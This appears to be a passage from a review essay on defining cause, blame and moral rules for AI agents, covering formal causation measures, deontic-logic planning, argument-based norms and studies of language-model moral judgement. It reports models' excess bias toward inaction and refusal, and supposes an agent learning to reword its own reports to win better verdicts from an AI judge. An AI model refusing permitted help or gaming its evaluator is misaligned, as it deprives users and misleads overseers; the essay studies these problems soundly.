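In the stories with only Henry and the AI, the theft required both, so each is a but-for cause. Each is therefore a cause under every version of the Halpern–Pearl definition, with a degree of responsibility of 1. This holds whether Henry's request is to make money or to hack a bank, and also when he and the AI swap roles. But people's causal ratings for the two ranged from 27 to 93.

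Other formal measures reproduce part of this pattern. Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame, for example, accounts for foresight. If Henry thought there was a 5% chance that his request for money would lead to a theft, his blame is 0.05, while an AI that knew what it was doing has blame 1. But when Henry orders the theft, he and the AI both foresee it and so have blame 1, whereas people rated Henry's blame at 87 and the AI's at 47.

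Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's measure of blameworthiness could explain that difference if the AI was unable to refuse, because an agent with no alternative action has no blameworthiness. But people assigned the AI an intermediate level of blame, as if they thought it had some freedom but less than a person. A modeller could represent this by giving the AI a high cost of refusing, but would need a basis for choosing the number.

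### Two readings of the gap

On one reading, the formal definitions leave out morally relevant factors. Someone who freely chooses to commit a crime is more at fault than someone whose harmless request leads to one, so a test that doesn't distinguish between them is too crude to base a penalty on. A designer who took this view would scale the agent's penalty according to how autonomously it acted, what it foresaw and which rules it broke.

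Copying people's blame ratings directly into an agent's penalties would make it more willing to cause harm when a user orders it to. Suppose a theft carries a penalty of 100, scaled by how much people blamed the AI in the second study. The agent loses 74 if it chooses to steal and 47 if a user orders it to. If the theft earns a reward of 60, the agent will steal only when ordered to.

On the other reading, people's judgements contain biases that an agent should not learn. A user's fault should not depend on whether a story describes the AI as one component or two, and harm that someone deliberately allows may be as bad as harm they cause, as in the tennis story. A designer who took this view would apply the same causal test regardless of who gave the order, and would treat omissions as seriously as actions. But the agent could then be penalized for every harm it might have prevented, which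 would be like blaming the 99 doctors who were never assigned to the patient. The designer would therefore still need norms about the agent's duties to limit the penalty.

Neither reading has to hold for every effect. Foresight is a reasonable ground for blame, unlike the number of components. The lower ratings for an AI in the same role as a human could fit either reading. People may rate the AI lower because they believe it cannot refuse an order, or they may do so because it is an AI, even if it could refuse. An experiment could separate these explanations by telling half the participants that the AI had refused similar orders before. Carro and Lagnado did not measure how much control people thought each party had.

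Hitchcock and Knobe argue that naming a cause helps people decide what to change. If so, a designer has a further reason not to copy the lower blame people assign for obedience, even if it is fair. A court judging the theft can choose among the user, the developer and the AI, but training can change only the AI. Reducing the AI's penalty because the user was more to blame would weaken the only incentive that training controls.

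Designers who train agents on human ratings may copy these patterns without meaning to. A reward model that learned from blame ratings like those in the second study would penalize a theft less when a user had ordered it.

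## Written rules and learned moral judgement as alternatives

A designer can constrain an agent without defining cause, blame or harm. One way is to write rules that the agent must follow. Another is to train the agent on judgements that people or a language model make about its conduct.

### An obligation in symbols

In *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Makarova and Abbas (2025) use a reward function to describe an agent's task and a separate formula in deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, to limit how the agent may carry it out. Their example is a home-care robot that gives reminders about medication, helps with the shower and makes breakfast. The fastest order for these tasks may clash with the custom that breakfast follows the shower, or that medication follows breakfast except on fasting days. They think designing a reward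 that balances speed against such customs has many pitfalls.

One of the rules they test applies to a robot on a small grid. In words, the robot ought to see to it that, with a probability of at least 85%, it reaches goal 2 without entering a hazard first. In symbols:

⊗[robot cstit: P≥0.85(¬hazard U goal₂)]

Here ⊗ means "ought", "cstit" means "sees to it that" and U means "until". The probability is the share of possible runs under the robot's policy in which the robot avoids the hazard until it reaches the goal.

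In this logic, an agent ought to bring about whatever holds when it acts optimally. If "optimally" referred to the task reward, the agent would be obliged to do whatever earned the most reward. Makarova and Abbas therefore suppose that the rule reflects a second reward function, but they never write it down. They suspect that for some rules no function that adds up rewards step by step would work. The algorithm uses only the formula, which the designer supplies.

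### Searching for the best permitted policy

The algorithm starts from a policy that satisfies the rule and improves it one state at a time:

1. Calculate how likely the agent is to satisfy the formula from each state under its current policy.
2. For each action available in a state, calculate the same probability if the agent took that action once and then returned to its current policy.
3. Discard actions that fall below the threshold. If the agent can no longer satisfy the formula from that state, keep them all.
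4. Switch to the remaining action with the highest expected return, if it improves on the current one.
5. Repeat until no state changes.

Makarova and Abbas offer a proof that this process ends with a policy that satisfies the rule and cannot be improved by any permitted change in a single state. A better policy may still exist if reaching it requires changing the policy in two states at once.

The proof has a gap because the algorithm applies the threshold separately in each state. Suppose the robot's first move takes it into a corridor 90% of the time and into a hazard otherwise. From the corridor, a slow route always reaches the goal, while a fast route earns more but reaches it only 86% of the time. With the slow route, the robot has a 90% chance of reaching the goal from the start. The algorithm accepts the fast route because 86% is above the threshold, but the chance from the start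 then falls to 0.9 × 0.86, or about 77%, which is too low to satisfy the rule. The algorithm could avoid this error by recalculating the probability from the starting state before accepting each change.

The tests used two environments, with four and six states, that were small enough to find the best policy by trying every one. The algorithm found the best policy for both rules in the smaller environment. In the larger one, when the rule required the robot to reach a certain square with a probability of at least 30%, the algorithm stopped at a policy worth 26.03, while the best was worth 78.71. It also failed to find the best policy under the hazard rule. Choosing some permitted actions at random helped, but at most 42 of 100 runs then found the best policy. The algorithm also requires the environment's transition probabilities, which a learning agent usually doesn't know.

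Such a rule depends only on how likely each sequence of states is. It therefore has the weakness that Richens and colleagues proved for factual objectives, and cannot distinguish between their two treatments with equal survival rates. A designer could replace "hazard" with "the agent caused a fire", but would then need a definition of cause to decide when that is true.

### Rules with exceptions

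Many norms have exceptions that a fixed formula would have to list in advance. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, a doctoral thesis by Benoît Alcaraz, handles them with a panel of automated advisors that represent stakeholders such as the user, the police or the manufacturer. The advisors argue over whether each norm applies in the current situation. Some arguments defeat others, and the undefeated ones determine whether the agent has violated the norm. The agent learns from these judgements as well as from its task reward, and prioritises compliance over the task. Alcaraz tested the system on a simulated taxi with norms such as a ban on speeding.

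Writing every argument by hand would be slow, so a second program extracts the exceptions from records of behavior. The designer still has to supply the norm. The thesis also tries to stop agents from creating exceptions on purpose, so causation still matters even in a system built on rules.

### Combining a language model with causal theory

Zhang, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Synergizing Large Language Models and Theory for Human-like Causal Reasoning*, use a language model to read a story and list its events. For each event, the model records whether it was an actual cause under the modified Halpern–Pearl definition, a but-for cause, sufficient by itself, a breach of a norm, or intended. A fixed procedure then converts these entries into a yes-or-no answer.

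In one story, Janet forgets to oil a machine. Kate, who works in another department and has no duty to oil it, notices and does nothing, and the machine breaks down. The benchmark's correct answer is that Kate's inaction caused the breakdown. The procedure gives the same answer, because her inaction was an actual cause and she intended it.

Zhang and colleagues first tested the method on 187 stories from published experiments, where the correct answer is whatever most participants said. GPT-4 got 66.8% right on its own and 75.5% with the method. The average person matches the majority on 69.6% of these stories, although the best matches it every time. On a larger benchmark of 1,093 stories, where always answering "yes" would score 53.8%, the method raised GPT-4's score from 63.8% to 71.8%.

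Most of GPT-4's gain came from the fixed procedure. When GPT-4 filled in the same entries but gave its own verdict, it scored only 64.3% on the larger benchmark. Zhang and colleagues conclude that language models do not identify actual causes reliably enough and that the method needs a more formal component for this step.

The larger benchmark cannot test whether the theory matches people's judgements. A language model wrote 930 of its stories by rewriting older ones, and the new stories kept the original answers. Zhang and colleagues report that the procedure answers every rewritten story correctly when it has the right entries. The benchmark therefore measures how well a model fills in the entries.

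### A stronger bias against acting

A language model can also judge conduct without a causal theory. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared several models' answers with people's. The first study used 22 dilemmas and a representative sample of 285 Americans.

The models favoured inaction more strongly than people did. Unlike people, they also tended to answer "no" however the question was worded. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives the example of a roommate who has a serious problem while you are on an important call. A model may answer "no" both when asked whether you should leave the call to help and when asked whether you should stay on it.

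Both biases may come from the training that turns a language model into a chatbot. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* reports that the chat version of Meta's Llama 3.1 showed both, while the version without that training showed neither. If a designer used a model with these biases to score an agent, the agent could receive a penalty for an act when the prompt is "Was this right?" and a reward for the same act when the prompt is "Was this wrong?"

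### Verdicts that change with the wording

*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) measures how much the presentation of a dispute affects language models' verdicts. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva collected 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were at fault in a dispute. One language model rewrote each post in 11 ways without changing the underlying conflict. Four others, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then judged who was at fault. For a sample of posts, van Nuenen and Sachdeva also changed how they asked for the verdict.

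| Change | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| None (same post judged again) | 8.3% |
| Trivial edit | 7.5% |
| Persuasive remark added | 10.8% |
| Retold in a neutral first- or third-person style | 24.3% |
| Explanation requested before the verdict | 22.8% |
| Instructions moved to a different part of the prompt | 22.5% |
| Post given with no instructions | 55.0% |

Retelling the story changed about a quarter of the verdicts, while trivial edits changed no more than chance did. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva attribute the effect of retelling to the narrator's point of view, but much of it probably comes from removing the forum's style and jargon. The original posts were already in the first person, and retelling them in a neutral first-person style still changed 21.3% of verdicts.

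Removing the instructions had the largest effect, partly because the models then often gave advice without blaming anyone. They found the narrator at fault in 38.2% of verdicts under the standard instructions and 9.2% without instructions. Changes in how the question was put still altered 19.4% of verdicts from models trained to reason at length before answering.

In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that models' answers were highly sensitive to changes as simple as relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)".

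This is a particular problem if a language model judges an agent by the agent's own reports. Training would then reward the agent for finding descriptions that get better verdicts, even if its conduct stayed the same.

### Changes that should matter

Some changes to a moral dilemma should affect how it is judged. Many people would condemn smuggling medicine for a stranger but accept it for one's own child. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) gave 22 models 302 dilemmas about breaking moral rules. They also gave the models versions that stressed the good consequences of breaking the rule, described the victims' suffering vividly or replaced strangers with family.

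Most of these changes made the models 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to break the rule. Stressing good consequences had the largest effect on most models. In a survey of 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas, replacing strangers with family had the largest effect (12.2 points) and stressing good consequences the smallest (8.3 points).

A model's agreement with people on the original dilemmas did not predict its agreement with them on how context should change the answer. One small model agreed with people on only 35% of the originals, yet its shifts in response to vivid suffering correlated with theirs at 0.61. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 50% and 0.20. A designer who checks a model's verdicts only on standard cases could therefore miss large differences in how it treats new circumstances.

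### The same verdict for different motives

A model may also agree with people about who acted well but attribute different motives to that person. In *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, Wu and Dreher (2026) used a story about a physician who learns of fraudulent billing and either keeps quiet or reports it to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. Five models and two groups of people (125 and 742) rated the physician's character and motives on scales from 1 to 6.

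The models' average character ratings across the four versions correlated at 0.90 to 0.95 with those of the smaller group, although four averages are too few for a correlation to show much. The table gives the change in each rating when the physician reported the fraud instead of keeping quiet.

| Rating | People | Range across the five models |
|---|---|---|
| Good character | +1.23 | +0.62 to +2.61 |
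| Acted from duty | +2.55 | +0.62 to +4.95 |
| Wanted to help others | −0.01 | +0.65 to +3.52 |
| Acted from self-interest | −0.80 | −3.07 to −0.31 |
| Wanted to harm a colleague | +0.66 | −0.38 to +0.49 |

People thought better of a physician who reported the fraud, but were also more likely to suspect the physician of hostility. The models instead attributed a greater desire to help. In four of the five models, hostile motives were also less closely linked to poor character ratings than they were among people.

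These differences would matter to a designer who wanted to penalize bad intentions. A language model might approve of reporting fraud, as most people do, and still miss an agent that files reports to damage a rival. Wu and Dreher tested only one story, so the pattern may not hold in others. Most of the models in these studies date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may have different biases.

### Reasons written in prose

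*Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) describes how the AI company Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, and Anthropic uses it in training them. The company says that it generally prefers good values and judgement to strict rules, and that it tries to explain the rules it does set. It still sets a few absolute prohibitions, including one against giving significant help to an attack with biological weapons.

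For less extreme cases, Anthropic lists eight factors that affect how much weight Claude should give to a possible harm:

- how probable the harm is
- the counterfactual impact of Claude's action, which is smaller if, for example, the information is freely available
- how severe the harm is and whether anyone could reverse it
- how many people it affects
- whether Claude is the proximate cause, meaning that it did the harm directly instead of helping a person who did it
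- whether those affected consented
- how responsible Claude is, for example if someone deceived it
- how vulnerable the people involved are

Several of these correspond to quantities that researchers have tried to define formally, but the document gives no definitions, weights or formula. Counterfactual impact and proximate cause can also conflict. In Herlau's forest, Albert's campfire makes no difference to whether the forest eventually burns, but it is the direct cause of the fire.

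An example from Anthropic shows that low counterfactual impact does not always justify helping. Claude can tell a user which household chemicals are dangerous to mix, partly because the information is easy to find and useful for safety. If the user asks for step-by-step instructions for making dangerous gases, Claude should hesitate even though the user could find them elsewhere. Anthropic suggests that Claude imagine 1,000 people sending the same message and choose the best response to all of them, which makes the decision more like choosing a policy than judging one person's intentions.

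In the document, Anthropic also holds Claude to a higher standard for what it does on its own initiative than for what a user tells it to do. Anthropic compares this to holding a financial adviser more responsible for a bad investment made unprompted than for one made on a client's instructions. The participants in Carro and Lagnado's experiments made a similar distinction, and an agent trained to copy it has less incentive to refuse harmful orders. Anthropic limits the leniency for instructed actions by saying that Claude should not help people who have clearly shown an intention to harm others.

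Anthropic says Claude should never treat an unhelpful answer as automatically safe, since refusing can deprive people of useful information or help. This guidance should counteract a bias toward inaction, but only if the trained model applies it as Anthropic intends. The Claude model that van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested predates the document, so their results do not show whether the document's explanations make verdicts more stable.

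### When behavior counts as moral

Knoks and Slavkovik argue that an agent's behavior can be called moral only relative to a moral standard. For a reinforcement learner, the natural standard is a reward function that represents only moral value, separate from the reward for the task. An action is then morally right if it belongs to the policy that is optimal for that function. They also favor methods that can justify a verdict by citing reasons for and against the action, as someone might explain missing dinner with a friend by saying that a child was drowning.

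Knoks and Slavkovik apply these ideas to earlier proposals. One used rewards inferred from demonstrations to train an agent to play Pac-Man without eating ghosts. Those rewards mixed the aims of the game with the intended prohibition, so Knoks and Slavkovik find no basis for calling the resulting behavior moral. Another proposal gives each ethical value its own reward function and ranks the values in a fixed order. They consider this second proposal much better but object to the fixed ranking. Saving a drowning child matters more than keeping a dinner promise, but in other situations a promise might matter more than someone's welfare.

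Of the approaches described here, the Pinocchio system comes closest to meeting these criteria. It keeps violations separate from the task reward, and its advisors give reasons why a norm does or does not apply. It qualifies only if the norms are moral ones, since the same system could enforce traffic law or company policy. Knoks and Slavkovik doubt that simply declaring a set of norms moral is enough.

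Makarova and Abbas's method meets the first criterion only if there really is a second reward function, as they assume, and it represents moral value. The method doesn't meet the other criterion, because the formula requires the robot to avoid the hazard but doesn't include the reason.

A reward model trained on people's verdicts could meet the first criterion if the raters judged only morality. In practice, one score often covers both helpfulness and harm, which brings back the Pac-Man problem. Knoks and Slavkovik add that an agent trained on human feedback can justify its decisions only on the grounds that it maximized the reward. The method of Zhang and colleagues gives reasons, such as a broken norm, but it determines what caused an outcome, not whether anyone acted wrongly.

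Anthropic's constitution handles reasons well because its eight factors count for or against an action and can vary in importance with the situation, unlike factors in a fixed ranking. But it doesn't separate moral value from other aims. The harms it lists for Claude to weigh include legal, financial and reputational damage to Anthropic, so avoiding a harm may sometimes serve the company's interests more than morality.

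An agent could meet the first criterion and still behave terribly. In another proposal that Knoks and Slavkovik assess, an agent does not know whether it is ethical to bake people a cake or to kill them, but it can ask. Its best policy is to ask first and then do whatever it is told is ethical. If it is told that killing is ethical, then killing is morally right by the agent's own standard.
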